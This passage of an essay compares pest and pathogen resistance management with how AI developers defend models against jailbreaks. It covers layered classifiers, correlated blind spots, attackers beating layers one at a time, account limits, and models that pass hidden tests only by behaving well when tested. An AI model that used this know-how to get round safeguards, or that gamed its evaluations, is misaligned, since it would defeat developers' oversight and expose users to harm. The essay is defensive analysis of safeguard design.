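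Suppose one gene copy in 1,000 is resistant, refuges cover 10% of the land, and 10 million larvae hatch evenly across it. A full dose kills all the larvae with one resistant copy that hatch on the crop, while a weaker dose lets a tenth of them live.

| Resistant copies | Larvae | Survivors in the refuge | Survivors on the crop, full dose | Survivors on the crop, weaker dose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
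| Two | 10 | 1 | 9 | 9 |
| One | 19,980 | 1,998 | 0 | 1,798 |
| None | 9,980,010 | 998,001 | 0 | 0 |

After the full dose, the million or so survivors carry 2,018 resistant copies of the gene out of about 2 million, a frequency of 0.00101. After the weaker dose they carry 3,816, a frequency of about 0.0019, nearly double the starting value. Without a refuge, the full dose would kill all but the ten larvae with two resistant copies, and all their offspring would be resistant.

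In general, let q be the frequency of the resistant copy, r the refuge's share of the land, and h the share of one-copy insects that survive on the crop. Overall, a share s = r + (1 − r)·h of one-copy insects survives. If insects mate at random, the frequency in the next generation is:

q′ = (q² + q(1 − q)·s) / (q² + 2q(1 − q)·s + (1 − q)²·r)

In this example, resistance takes more than 110 generations to reach a frequency of 10% under the full dose, and seven under the weaker dose.

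Small departures from the ideal conditions for a refuge can greatly speed up resistance. Campagne, Smouse and colleagues (2016), in *Impact of violated high‐dose refuge assumptions on evolution of Bt resistance*, modelled a 20% refuge and a starting resistance frequency of 0.0001. Resistance took about 2,500 generations to reach 10% when it was strictly recessive and mating was random, but about 30 when 2.5% of insects with one copy of the resistance gene survived on the crop and resistant insects were slightly more likely to mate with each other. Field studies usually can't detect such small departures.

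The US Environmental Protection Agency defines a high dose as one meant to kill about 95% of insects with one copy of a resistance gene. Campagne and colleagues calculate that if the other 5% survive, farmers would typically need a refuge of more than 25% to hold off resistance for 40 generations.

### What happened in the field

When farmers first planted Bt crops in the 1990s, some models predicted that pests would evolve resistance in as little as three years. *Global Patterns of Insect Resistance to Transgenic Bt Crops* (2023), a review led by the entomologist Bruce Tabashnik, covers 73 cases from the next 25 years. Each case is the response of one pest species in one country to one Bt toxin.

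Cases of practical resistance rose from 3 in 2005 to 26 in 2020. In these cases, more than half the insects in a population are resistant and the crop works less well in the field. In 30 other cases, the insects had not become less susceptible. The remaining 17 were early warnings, in which susceptibility had fallen but the crop still worked. *Global Patterns of Insect Resistance to Bt Crops* (Tabashnik, 2025) updates the totals to 80 cases, including 30 of practical resistance.

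The clearest evidence that refuges matter comes from the pink bollworm, a moth whose larvae eat cotton seeds. In Arizona most growers planted the required refuges, and ordinary cotton made up more than 25% of the crop every year from 1996 to 2005. The moth stayed susceptible, although it has five generations a year there and researchers had bred resistant strains in the laboratory. From 2006 mass releases of sterile moths replaced refuges, and in 2018 the US government declared the pest eradicated from the country's cotton-growing areas.

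India required refuges of at least 20%, but most growers did not plant them. Legal planting of Bt cotton began in 2002, and researchers found resistance in insects collected in 2008. By 2015, resistance to a newer cotton with two toxins was also widespread.

China didn't require refuges. In the Yangtze River Valley, ordinary cotton averaged 13% of the crop from 2007 to 2009, and tests found a small but significant rise in resistance between 2008 and 2010. Farmers then switched to second-generation hybrid seed, about a quarter of which grows into ordinary cotton, and susceptibility returned between 2011 and 2015. According to *Global Patterns of Resistance to Bt Crops Highlighting Pink Bollworm* (Tabashnik and Carrière, 2019), the farmers apparently wanted short-term savings and yields, and didn't know they were planting a refuge.

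The three countries differ in more than their refuges. India has millions of small farms, and dealers there sold unapproved Bt seed for years. Genetic differences are unlikely to explain the countries' different outcomes, because Fabrick and colleagues found that resistance involves the same genes in insects from all three. The reversal in China is especially persuasive because it happened within one region after the refuge grew.

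Large refuges may also make up for a low dose. The first Bt cotton did not deliver a high dose to the *Helicoverpa* moths that attack it. Australia kept refuges of 70%, and its two species remained susceptible. The United States required as little as 4%, and its species was resistant by 2002. Tabashnik concludes that refuges can delay resistance even when the dose is too low, although this comparison is between different species.

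### Why refuges fail

A refuge can do little if one copy of a resistance gene is enough for an insect to survive on the crop, because the offspring of resistant and susceptible insects then survive there too. This happened with a maize stem borer in South Africa. Bt maize covered less than 30% of the maize area where resistance emerged, so susceptible insects had plenty of ordinary maize to feed on. But resistance was dominant, and researchers found no fitness cost. Campagne and colleagues estimate that resistance reached 10% in about 14 generations, or seven years, close to their model's prediction.

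The size of the fitness cost may also affect the outcome. *Fitness Costs and Incomplete Resistance Associated with Delayed Evolution of Practical Resistance* (Carrière and Tabashnik, 2023) compared laboratory strains of pests that had developed practical resistance in the field with strains of pests that had not. On food without the toxin, resistant insects were 14% less fit than susceptible ones in the first group and 30% less fit in the second. The evidence for this difference is borderline (P = 0.054) and depends on leaving out one species whose costs the researchers think earlier studies underestimated. With that species included, the 30% falls to 21%, and the difference could easily be chance.

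A fitness cost can reverse resistance only if enough insects live where that cost applies. For a typical fitness cost of about 25%, Campagne and colleagues calculate that refuges would usually have to exceed 30% of the crop for resistance to decline.

Refuges also fail because farmers don't plant them. *Governing evolution* (Carrière, Brown and colleagues, 2019) treats the insects' susceptibility as a shared resource. A grower who plants a refuge bears the cost alone, but every grower in the area benefits. In India, seed companies supplied refuge seed in a separate bag, and nobody audited whether the more than 7 million growers planted it. In Brazil, where refuges were voluntary, as few as 20% of growers may have followed the recommendations. Australia did better with audits and contracts that let the seed company refuse future sales to growers who broke the rules.

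*Sustainable agriculture and GM crops*, a study of India's Ballari district, found that pink bollworms caused massive yield losses in the second decade of Bt cotton. Good compliance with refuge requirements doesn't guarantee success. *Scientific assessment of the 2024 post‐market environmental monitoring report* (Messéan, Devos and colleagues, 2026) found that growers of Bt maize mostly complied in Spain and fully complied in Portugal. The European corn borer showed no practical resistance in north-eastern Spain, but the Mediterranean corn borer had consistently low susceptibility to the toxin.

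A refuge must also produce enough susceptible insects. Afzal, Ijaz and colleagues (2024), in *Resistance of Lepidopteran Pests to Bacillus thuringiensis Toxins*, report that a refuge can delay resistance if it covers 4% of the crop, or 20% if farmers spray it with other insecticides. Crowding in a small refuge can also reduce the supply of susceptible insects. Even when everything works, Hackett and Bonsall (2016), in *Type of fitness cost influences the rate of evolution of resistance*, conclude from a model that a high dose and a refuge alone won't preserve susceptibility in the long term if insects can evolve resistance.

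### Keeping drug-sensitive cancer cells alive

Cancer cells don't mate, but they compete for space and nutrients. Doctors often give patients with advanced cancer the highest tolerable dose until the disease gets worse. *A Phase 1b Adaptive Androgen Deprivation Therapy Trial* argues that this selects as strongly as possible for resistance and rarely leads to a cure. Adaptive therapy instead pauses treatment while many drug-sensitive cells are still alive, so they hold back the resistant ones.

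Zhang, Cunningham and colleagues (2017), in *Integrating evolutionary dynamics into treatment of metastatic castrate-resistant prostate cancer*, modelled three competing types of prostate cancer cell. A simpler version with two types shows the idea. If R is the number of resistant cells, S the number of sensitive cells, K the largest number the tissue can support, and a how strongly a sensitive cell competes with a resistant one, then resistant cells grow at this fraction of their maximum rate:

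1 − (R + a·S)/K

Suppose the tissue can support 100 units of cells and contains 5 units of resistant cells and 75 of sensitive cells, and that a is 1. The resistant cells then grow at 20% of their maximum rate. If a drug kills all the sensitive cells, the resistant cells grow at 95% of that maximum. The smaller a is, the less the sensitive cells slow the resistant ones.

Zhang and colleagues tested the approach with abiraterone, a drug that stops the body making testosterone. Patients stopped taking it when their blood level of PSA, a protein used to track prostate cancer, fell below half its starting level. They resumed when PSA returned to its starting level. *Evolution-based mathematical models significantly prolong response to abiraterone* reports the later results for 17 patients and compares them with 16 who were eligible for the trial but chose standard dosing.

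| Result | Adaptive therapy | Standard dosing |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 17 | 16 |
| Median time until the cancer progressed | 33.5 months | 14.3 months |
| Median survival | 58.5 months | 31.3 months |

Patients on adaptive therapy spent 46% of their time in the trial without the drug. Four were still cycling on and off the drug after 53 to 70 months, while the cancer had progressed in everyone on standard dosing.

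The main objection is that patients were not randomly assigned to the two groups. Those who chose standard dosing may have differed in ways that affected their survival. *Response to Mistry*, a reply to a critic of the first results, argues that the groups had similar tumour grades and PSA levels before treatment, but accepts that the comparison is not a randomised control. It also argues that the analysis of the first 11 patients was cautious, because it counted the cancer as having progressed in all of them when it had progressed in only two.

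The trial was also very small. It estimated that adaptive therapy cut the risk of death at any given time by 59%, but the data are compatible with anything from 17% to 80%. Earlier trials of intermittent hormone treatment are another reason for caution. *Systems biology successes and areas for opportunity in prostate cancer* reports that they found little or no difference in cancer outcomes between intermittent and continuous treatment. Those trials show that breaks from a drug are not enough by themselves, but they did not test treatment that responds to each patient's tumour, because every patient followed the same fixed schedule.

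### What a refuge needs

Three conditions stand out from the farming and cancer evidence:

- Susceptible organisms must mate or compete with resistant ones. Otherwise they survive without slowing resistance.
- Resistance should have a fitness cost. A refuge can delay resistance without one, as in the worked example, but a cost makes the delay longer and can sometimes reverse resistance.
- People must be able to tolerate the harm in the refuge. A cotton grower loses part of a crop, and a patient lives with a tumour that doctors are monitoring.

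None of this research discusses AI. The four comparisons below are new. They draw on published work only for experimental results and facts about AI practice.

| AI practice | Does it hold back resistant attacks or behaviour? | Does resistance have a cost? | Is the harm tolerable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allowing low-risk requests | Only by reducing the number of people searching | Sometimes, since jailbreaks can make answers worse | Yes, if the developer judges the risk correctly |
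| Vetted access for experts | Hardly, since experts and attackers stay apart | Sometimes, for the same reason | Yes, if the vetting works |
| Paid reporting of flaws | Partly, when paid searchers find attackers' jailbreaks | Yes, since keeping a jailbreak secret forfeits the payment | Yes, if fixes follow quickly |
| Keeping some tests out of training | No, but it can reveal hidden failures | Not necessarily | Yes, if testing happens before release |

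### Allowing low-risk requests

Developers sometimes permit requests they used to block, as Anthropic did when it let Fable 5.1 search source code for vulnerabilities. People who only wanted help with that search no longer need a jailbreak. Most accounts in the 2023 collection of "Do Anything Now" prompts shared a jailbreak just once, so many of these users may have had no lasting interest in beating safeguards.

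This could reduce selection pressure, but it doesn't dilute anything. If the bookshop lets customers ask where a novel's last chapter is set, a jailbreak that reveals the murderer works as well as before. Jailbreaks can make a model's answers worse, which gives people a reason to use the permitted route, but the lower quality doesn't deter an attacker whose request is still forbidden.

Suppose 1,000 people are looking for a jailbreak, each with a 1% chance of finding one in a given month. If a looser rule satisfies 900 of them, the expected number of discoveries that month falls from ten to one. But there is still a 63% chance that at least one of the other 100 succeeds, and others can copy the discovery. If the 900 were the least skilled searchers, the benefit would be even smaller.

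A developer could measure the effect by loosening the rules for one subject and keeping them unchanged for a similar one. If allowing more requests works like a refuge, new jailbreaks for the requests that remain forbidden should become rarer in the first subject than in the second.

### Vetted access for experts

Vetted access gives a more capable or less restricted model to people whose identity and purpose the developer has checked, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5. Fewer skilled people may then look for jailbreaks, because some can do their legitimate work without one.

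But a refuge works only if its insects reach the treated field and mate with the resistant survivors, which helps keep the population susceptible. Vetted access has to keep attackers away from the less restricted model, and a stolen account that lets one in doesn't make attackers any more susceptible to safeguards. Vetted access is therefore more like a prescription, which limits who can use a powerful drug. It may be a good policy, but evidence that refuges work doesn't support it.

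### Paid reporting of flaws

Some companies pay outsiders who report flaws. A searcher who might have posted a jailbreak or saved it can instead sell it to the developer, who fixes the flaw. These payments are closer to the sterile moths that replaced refuges in Arizona than to refuges themselves, because they leave nothing untreated. Tabashnik puts the number of moths released from 2006 to 2014 at 11.4 billion. A resistant moth that mates with a sterile one has no offspring, and a jailbreak sold to the developer may likewise never reach other attackers.

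The parallel also suggests how paying for jailbreak reports could fail. Sterile moths work because there are enough of them to find most of the wild ones. Paid reports weaken attackers only if they cover the jailbreaks that attackers have or would soon find, which is likely only when jailbreaks are few. Payment can also draw in new searchers, some of whom may sell what they find to a higher bidder. A reward achieves little if the developer closes the report without fixing the flaw. Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that several leading developers don't offer a concrete way to report a jailbreak.

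### Keeping some tests out of training

Training a model against a test can favour behaviour that passes the test without being good. A test that never influences training doesn't create this pressure, so it resembles an unsprayed field.

A test kept out of training doesn't act on the rest of the population as a refuge would. In the banana example, such a test for the hidden cheat "indeed" would not have slowed the cheat's spread, but it would have revealed the cheat to the developer. These tests can also reveal a large gap in resistance. For example, GPT-5.6 resisted OpenAI's automated attacker, GPT-Red, much better than it resisted the hardest attacks OpenAI had kept out of training.

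These tests can also become less reliable with repeated use. Suppose a developer trains 20 versions of a model and releases one that passes the hidden test. If each version has an independent 5% chance of passing only because it has learned to behave well in tests, there is a 64% chance that at least one of the 20 is such a version. Choosing between versions is a form of selection too, even though the test never changes any weights. Developers therefore need to limit how often they use a hidden test to choose between versions, and replace the test from time to time.

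### Why not leave a dangerous failure open?

One serious argument for leaving an easy jailbreak open is that it might keep attackers from looking for a better one, since they have little need for sophisticated methods while the easy one works.

The argument fails for a dangerous jailbreak because attackers who use it already have what the safeguard was meant to keep from them. Using an easy jailbreak also doesn't weaken harder ones, whereas a resistant moth that mates with a susceptible one has less resistant offspring. An attacker can use the easy jailbreak and keep a harder one in reserve, and more capable attackers can go on searching while everyone else uses the easy method.

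The possible harm also differs in scale. Farmers can accept some damage in a refuge because each insect eats only a little. But a single AI answer that helps someone build a weapon could do more damage than a developer could justify by delaying other attacks. If the answers were harmless enough to leave available, the developer could simply permit the request.

Adaptive therapy also doesn't support leaving a known AI failure unpatched. *A Phase 1b Adaptive Androgen Deprivation Therapy Trial* proposes the approach for patients whom doctors cannot cure, but a company that runs its own model can often block a known jailbreak for every user at once, even if it can't prevent all future ones.

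The farming evidence also does not support weak patches. The strategy keeps a small area free of the toxin and uses a dose everywhere else that kills nearly every insect without full resistance. In the worked example, resistance spread much faster when the dose across the crop was weaker. If jailbreaks behave at all similarly, a patch that stops only the crudest versions would leave attackers with partial successes to build on.

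A developer may still have good reasons to delay a patch. For example, it might block too many harmless requests or make another failure worse. These reasons would apply even if attackers never adapted.

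## Combination therapy, rotation and layered safeguards

Combination therapy treats all the organisms with several drugs at once, whereas refuges leave some untreated. AI companies do something similar when they surround a model with several safeguards, since a jailbreak has to get past every layer, just as a bacterium has to resist every drug. A common arrangement combines a safety classifier that screens requests, a model trained to refuse harmful ones, and a second classifier that screens the model's answers.

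### Two drugs together or in sequence

Suppose an infection contains a billion bacteria. One in 100 million resists drug A, and one in a million resists drug B, so about 10 bacteria resist A and about 1,000 resist B. If the two kinds of resistance arise independently, only one bacterium in 100 trillion resists both. Roughly one such patient in 100,000 would carry a bacterium that could survive both drugs.

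Giving the same drugs in sequence instead leaves bacteria that resist both. Drug A kills all but 10 bacteria. These regrow to a billion, all resistant to A, and about 1,000 of them also resist B, so they survive when the doctor switches to B. Starting with B doesn't solve the problem, because its 1,000 survivors also regrow to a billion, and about 10 of those resist A.

If N is the number of bacteria, and u<sub>A</sub> and u<sub>B</sub> are the shares that resist each drug, the expected number that survive both drugs given together is:

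N·u<sub>A</sub>·u<sub>B</sub>

When drug A is given first and the survivors regrow before drug B is given, the number of bacteria resistant to both is N·u<sub>B</sub>. Drug A no longer helps, because every bacterium exposed to B already resists A.

The benefit of combining drugs can disappear in several ways. One is cross-resistance, in which a single mutation protects against both drugs. If one bacterium in a billion has such a mutation, the infection contains about one doubly resistant cell, 100,000 times the earlier figure. The benefit also shrinks if all the bacteria resist A before treatment starts, because about 1,000 then survive the combination. And if A doesn't reach some part of the body, the bacteria there face only B.

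### Tuberculosis

Streptomycin was the first antibiotic to work against tuberculosis, but patients' bacteria soon became resistant. *Origins of Combination Therapy for Tuberculosis* (Kerantzas and Jacobs, 2017) describes samples in which the share of resistant bacteria rose from 1 in 88,750 to 1 in 367 within five weeks of treatment.

Britain's Medical Research Council then tried adding a second drug, para-aminosalicylic acid, to streptomycin and published the results as *Treatment of Pulmonary Tuberculosis with Streptomycin and Para-Amino-Salicylic Acid* (1950). Streptomycin resistance appeared in 70% of patients who took streptomycin alone and in at most 9% of those who took both drugs.

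A follow-up trial compared two doses of PAS. Five grams a day was enough to treat the disease, but 41% of patients on that dose developed streptomycin resistance within five months, compared with 7% of those on 20 grams. A second drug can therefore be strong enough to help the patient but too weak to prevent resistance to the first drug.

Doctors later added a third drug, isoniazid, which had led to resistance in 70% of cases within three months when patients took it alone. The three-drug treatment was the first that doctors considered a cure. Kerantzas and Jacobs explain its success with the same multiplication as above. They assume that one bacterium in 100,000 resists any one drug, and estimate that a severe case involves 100 million to 10 billion bacteria.

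| Drugs given together | Fully resistant bacteria expected among 100 million | Among 10 billion |
|---|---|---|
| One | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| Two | 0.01 | 1 |
| Three | 0.0000001 | 0.00001 |

By this estimate, two drugs are too few for the most severe cases. A third drug also helped patients whose strain already resisted one of the three, since the other two still worked. At the time, between 1% and 3% of people with tuberculosis had a strain resistant to any given drug.

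### HIV

The first HIV drugs failed even faster, with resistance evolving in nearly all patients within six months, and sometimes within weeks, according to *Understanding patterns of HIV multi-drug resistance* (Feder, Harper and colleagues, 2021). Doctors began prescribing three drugs together in 1995. *The clarifying role of time series data* reports that a patient's chance of developing resistance in a year of treatment fell from over 80% in the early 1990s to under 10% in the early 2010s, although the drugs also improved over that time.

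Triple therapy works because each drug alone can make the virus decline. Suppose an infected cell would normally infect four others, and each drug independently prevents 80% of new infections. If the virus resists one drug, the other two cut that number to 0.16. If it resists two, the third still cuts the number to 0.8. Both numbers are below one, so the virus dies out in either case, and it can spread only if it resists all three drugs.

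Resistance should therefore require several mutations at once, but in practice it often develops one drug at a time. Feder and colleagues discuss a trial in which 79 of 327 patients on triple therapy developed resistance within two years. In 35 of them, the virus resisted only one drug, which was always lamivudine. It resisted two drugs in 36 patients and all three in only eight.

The likely explanation is uneven dosing. A patient may miss doses, drugs leave the body at different speeds, and some drugs may reach certain tissues poorly. If only one drug is present for a while, a virus that resists it can multiply as it would under single-drug treatment. Feder and colleagues show that this can produce resistance in steps, but they think existing models are not detailed enough to test against patients' records.

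### Mixed results for other infections

The best-known successes of combination therapy are against tuberculosis and HIV. Siedentop, Kachalov and colleagues (2024), in *The effect of combining antibiotics on resistance*, looked at bacterial infections more widely. They found 42 trials that compared more antibiotics with fewer, and could analyse 29 of them, covering 5,054 patients. The odds of acquiring resistant bacteria were 1.23 times as high with more antibiotics, but the data were compatible with anything from a 32% reduction in the odds to more than a doubling.

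The effect varied by infection. Combinations cut the odds of resistance by 86% for *Helicobacter pylori*, which causes stomach ulcers, and by 82% for a group of bacteria related to tuberculosis. For *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, the hospital lung bacterium, the odds were more than three times as high with more drugs, although that estimate is very uncertain. One mechanism can protect bacteria against several antibiotics, and bacteria can also acquire resistance genes from their neighbours. In both cases, multiplying the chances of resistance to each drug underestimates the chance of resistance to the whole combination.

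An extra drug also gives bacteria something new to become resistant to. When Siedentop and colleagues counted only resistance to drugs that both groups of patients had received, combinations cut the odds by 61%. Patients on more drugs were more likely to need to change treatment because of side effects. Few of the trials were designed to measure resistance, and most were too small to detect even a large difference.

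### Crops with two toxins

Bt crops provide a test of combinations outside medicine. Seed companies have developed varieties that make two insect-killing toxins, so an insect must resist both to survive. Gryspeirt and Grégoire (2012), in *Effectiveness of the High Dose/Refuge Strategy for Managing Pest Resistance*, modelled how long such crops would stay effective with a 5% refuge. In the table, "rare" resistance means that 0.15% of the relevant gene copies are resistant at the start, and "common" means that 15% are.

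| Toxins in the crop | Resistance at the start | Generations until resistance reaches 50% |
|---|---|---|
| One, high dose | Rare | 48 |
| One, high dose | Common | 2 |
| Two, both high dose | Rare for both | More than 500 |
| Two, both high dose | Common for one | More than 500 |
| Two, both high dose | Common for both | 8 |
| Two, both lower dose | Rare for both | 21 to 25 |
| Two, one high and one lower dose | Common for the high-dose toxin only | 9 to 20 |

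The fourth row suggests that a combination can survive the loss of one component, provided the other toxin kills every insect without full resistance to it. The last row shows what happens when that toxin is weaker. Results were less favourable in a model of western corn rootworm, a beetle that attacks maize. *Applying a computer model to evaluate the evolution of resistance* found that the advantage of two-toxin maize shrank as resistance to one toxin became more common. When 80% of the beetles' copies of the relevant gene carried resistance to that toxin at the start, the crop lasted about as long as one with a single toxin.

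The order in which companies release the toxins also matters. In *Transgenic plants expressing two Bacillus thuringiensis toxins delay insect resistance evolution*, Zhao, Cao and colleagues reported an experiment that supported the use of two-toxin plants. But in a separate experiment, described in *Concurrent use of transgenic plants*, they found that insects adapted to these plants faster when plants with only one of the toxins grew alongside them. The one-toxin plants let insects evolve resistance one step at a time.

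The same thing may have happened in American cotton fields. Tabashnik reports that a major pest there, *Helicoverpa zea*, already resisted the original toxin when two-toxin cotton arrived in 2003. Farmers grew both one-toxin and two-toxin cotton until 2010, and the insect now resists both toxins. Australia replaced its one-toxin cotton without such an overlap, and two related pests there remained susceptible to both toxins. But the species differ and Australia had kept much larger refuges, so the overlap may not explain the whole difference.

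Both countries have since introduced cotton with three toxins. Australian pests are susceptible to all three, but only one of the three in the American variety still works against many *H. zea* populations, and the first signs of resistance to that toxin have appeared.

Cross-resistance can weaken a combination even when both toxins are new. Rootworms that resisted one toxin in maize also resisted a related one, according to *Broad-spectrum resistance to Bacillus thuringiensis toxins by western corn rootworm*, and some companies had put those two toxins in the same plant.

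### Taking turns with antibiotics and insecticides

Doctors and farmers can rotate treatments instead of combining them, so that bacteria or insects adapting to one treatment lose their advantage when the next one begins.

The largest trial of rotation in hospitals took place in eight European intensive care units. Van Duijn, Verbrugghe and colleagues (2018), in *The effects of antibiotic cycling and mixing on antibiotic resistance*, compared two schedules for three types of antibiotic. Under cycling, doctors preferred one type for six weeks, then switched to another. Under mixing, the preferred type changed with every new course of treatment. In monthly checks, 23% of patients carried resistant bacteria during cycling and 22% during mixing, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

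A later analysis of individual patients, *The effects of antibiotic cycling and mixing* (Van Duijn, Verbrugghe and colleagues, 2022), found that 7.3% of patients acquired resistant bacteria during cycling and 5.1% during mixing, but the difference was not statistically significant. In a study of a single unit, *Evaluation of a Mixing versus a Cycling Strategy of Antibiotic Use*, mixing did slightly worse, partly because a contaminated skin-care product had caused an outbreak. These comparisons show only that the schedule of rotation made little difference. None of them tested rotation against ordinary practice or against giving each patient several drugs at once.

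*Optimal management strategy of insecticide resistance under various insect life histories* (Sudo, Takahashi and colleagues, 2017) cites an earlier review of 16 published models comparing insecticide mixtures with rotation. Mixtures did better in 14 models and rotation in one, with no clear difference in the other. Mixtures also usually did better in the paper's own simulations. Rotation often remained effective no longer than using one insecticide until it failed and then switching.

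Rotation does better than a mixture when the mixture would kill almost every susceptible adult before mating. The few survivors of the mixture resist both insecticides and can mate only with one another, while rotation lets insects susceptible to the insecticide not in use survive and breed. Many field researchers also distrust mixtures because mixtures select for resistance to both insecticides at once. Sudo and colleagues found that mixtures lose much of their advantage when cross-resistance exists.

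### Why vaccines last longer than drugs

Pathogens evolve resistance to most drugs more readily than to vaccines. Most *Staphylococcus aureus* samples from British hospitals resisted penicillin within six years of its introduction, whereas most human vaccines have worked for decades. *Why does drug resistance readily evolve but vaccine resistance does not?* (Kennedy and Read, 2017) argues that this is because vaccines act before an infection takes hold and prompt the immune system to attack many parts of the pathogen.

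Doctors usually prescribe a drug after symptoms appear, when the patient may already carry billions of pathogens. A vaccine prepares the immune system before infection, so the pathogen population stays small. In rodents, vaccination reduced the peak number of tuberculosis bacteria by a factor of 100 to 100,000. Even a hundredfold reduction in the imaginary infection above would cut the expected number of bacteria resistant to drug A from 10 to 0.1.

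The immune system also attacks a pathogen in many places. After a tetanus booster, a healthy person has about 100 different antibodies against the tetanus toxin. The set differs between people, so a variant that escapes one person's antibodies may not escape another's.

Vaccines have failed where one of these advantages was missing. Two generations of vaccines against Marek's disease, a viral disease of chickens, prevented illness but let the virus multiply and spread, and the virus evolved to make both less effective. In farmed fish, single mutations let a bacterium escape several of the immune system's lines of attack at once, much like cross-resistance to a combination of drugs. These cases fit the explanation, but there are few of them, and Kennedy and Read already knew the outcomes when they proposed it.

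Their definition of resistance also excludes some ways a vaccine can lose its effect, such as when it suppresses the strains it targets and other common strains replace them, as happened with pneumococcal vaccines. For AI, this outcome would count as displacement, which can matter as much as resistance to the people affected.

### Layers that share a blind spot

The same multiplication applies to layered AI safeguards. If two layers each let through 1% of attacks and their failures are independent, 0.01% get past both. If they fail on exactly the same attacks, 1% still get through.

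Most real systems probably fall somewhere in between. If the layers let through shares p<sub>1</sub> and p<sub>2</sub> of attacks, and r is the correlation between their failures, the share that gets past both is:

p<sub>1</sub>·p<sub>2</sub> + r·√(p<sub>1</sub>(1 − p<sub>1</sub>)·p<sub>2</sub>(1 − p<sub>2</sub>))

If two safeguards each miss 1% of attacks and their misses are independent, 0.01% of attacks get past both. A correlation of 0.1 between their misses raises that to about 0.11%, or about 11 times as many successful attacks.

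Suppose the bookshop uses one classifier to check customers' questions and another to check the assistant's answers, and trains both only on English examples. A question in French about a French novel may get past both, even if both work well in English. The AI counterpart of two drugs with unrelated mechanisms would be two layers that are trained on different data or examine different evidence.

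Developers can look for shared blind spots by running the same attacks against each layer separately. If 100 of 10,000 attacks beat each layer and the failures are independent, about one attack should beat both. If 40 do, the layers have much the same weakness. This test can still overstate the layers' independence, because old attacks were not necessarily aimed at weaknesses that the layers share. Pahwa and colleagues trained attackers that also improved against an outside classifier, which suggests that such weaknesses exist.

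The other ways that drug combinations fail also have AI counterparts. A layer that covers only biology, or works poorly in some languages, leaves gaps, as a drug does in tissues it barely reaches. If a new layer is added to one that attackers can already beat, only the new layer offers protection, as with the third toxin in American cotton. And if a company uses a layer alone in a cheaper product but combines it with others in its main product, attackers can learn to beat that layer in the cheaper product before they try the main one.

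### Beating layers one at a time

Independent layers offer much less protection if an attacker can work on them separately. If each try has a 1% chance of beating a given layer, an attacker who can work on two layers one at a time needs 200 tries on average, 100 for each layer. An attacker who must beat both at once needs 10,000. With three layers, the averages are 300 and one million.

The lower figures assume that attackers can tell which layer stopped them, and that a method for beating one layer still works when combined with a method for beating another. Under those assumptions, two layers are like two drugs given one after the other rather than together. When a doctor gives both drugs together, a bacterium that resists only one of them dies and its resistance is lost, but an attacker who has beaten only one layer can keep that method while working on the next.

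In 2025, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues reported in *STACK* that their attack succeeded 71% of the time against a layered system that had stopped every attack in earlier tests on the same requests. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* described an automated attack that found universal jailbreaks for two of the best-defended deployed systems. The attack used accounts exempt from bans, and the paper recommended monitoring for suspicious patterns across many requests.

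### Using different layers at the same time

Using different safeguards at the same time is the biological strategy that transfers best to AI, because multiplying the odds against an attacker does not depend on mating, competition or fitness costs. It requires only that the layers fail on different attacks and that attackers cannot easily beat them one at a time. The evidence from tuberculosis and crops suggests introducing new layers together, at full strength, before attackers learn to beat any of them separately.

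The main drawback of adding layers is more false positives. Two layers that each block 0.5% of harmless requests will together block up to 1%, and five will block up to 2.5%. A developer with two layers could avoid this by blocking a request only when both flag it, but attackers would then need to get past only one. If each layer independently misses 1% of attacks, about 2% would get through, twice as many as with a single layer.

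Checks also take time. Layers that run in parallel delay the answer only as long as the slowest one takes, but a classifier that checks the finished answer cannot start until the model has written it. More layers are therefore not always better. A third classifier trained on the same examples as the first two would add false positives and delay but little protection.

### Hiding which layer blocked a request

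Developers can make it harder for attackers to beat layers one at a time by giving the same response whichever layer blocks a request. If this worked completely, the attacker in the example above would need 10,000 tries instead of 200. This problem doesn't arise in medicine, because a bacterium cannot detect which drug killed its neighbours.

The practical benefit is probably smaller, because attackers may be able to practise on similar safeguards elsewhere, and some may guess correctly which layer stopped them. Ordinary users whose harmless requests fail would also not know whether to reword them, and outside researchers would find it harder to report a flaw precisely. To conceal the source of a block completely, the system might also have to wait for every layer to finish, which would slow its refusals.

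Hiding the source adds no protection when the layers share a blind spot, because an attack that exploits that blind spot gets past all of them. Hiding the source is therefore worth doing only when the layers already differ.

### Acting on accounts as well as requests

Each layer of safeguards lowers the chance that an attempt succeeds. Account limits lower the number of attempts, much as a vaccine lowers the number of pathogens. If there are T attempts and two independent layers, which an attempt gets past with probabilities p<sub>1</sub> and p<sub>2</sub>, the expected number of successes is T·p<sub>1</sub>·p<sub>2</sub>. The same formula gives the expected number of bacteria that resist two drugs.

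Suppose a company closes an account after 20 blocked requests. An attacker who needs 10,000 tries would use up about 500 accounts, while one who could beat the layers separately in 200 tries would need only about 10. Hidden layers and limits on accounts therefore work much better together than either does alone.

However, a fixed limit on the number of blocked requests would penalize heavy users. At the 0.05% false positive rate that Cunningham and colleagues reported, a programmer whose tools send 40,000 harmless requests would reach 20 blocks. A limit on the share of requests blocked would be fairer, and a person could review unusual cases before the company closes an account. But an attacker could continue during the review.

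Monitoring accounts also reduces users' privacy. The company has to store requests, link them to a person or organisation and look for patterns over days or weeks. Attackers can open new accounts, so the company may also want to verify identities, which requires more personal data. It could limit the intrusion by keeping full records only of blocked requests, but it would then miss patterns that appear only in requests its classifiers allowed.

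Account monitoring is also slow, because a pattern takes several requests to appear. It works best against attacks that need many tries or many answers, and does little against someone who already has a working jailbreak and needs only one answer. Still, it ranks second only to using different layers at once, because it limits how often a blocked attacker can try again.

### Rotating defences

Rotation transfers least well to AI. If a company alternates weekly between two layers that each let through 1% of attacks, 1% get through every week. Using both at once would reduce that to 0.01% if the layers fail independently.

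Rotating insecticides can help because susceptible insects can become more common again while one is out of use. Rotating AI safeguards lacks this benefit because an attacker can save a jailbreak until the vulnerable layer returns.

Changing a layer could still interrupt an attacker's long search, because what worked against the old version may fail against the new one. But the developer must make each version different enough to have this effect and test it for regressions, and users may find that a request that worked one day fails the next. If each new version took as long to produce as Sangfor's patches, a company would have to prepare many versions in advance to change its classifier every hour.

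A developer could instead use different versions of a classifier for different accounts at the same time, much as different people have different antibodies. A jailbreak that spread online would then work for only some of the people who copied it. This would not stop a determined attacker, who needs just one account on which the jailbreak works, and some users would have more harmless requests blocked than others because their version made more mistakes.
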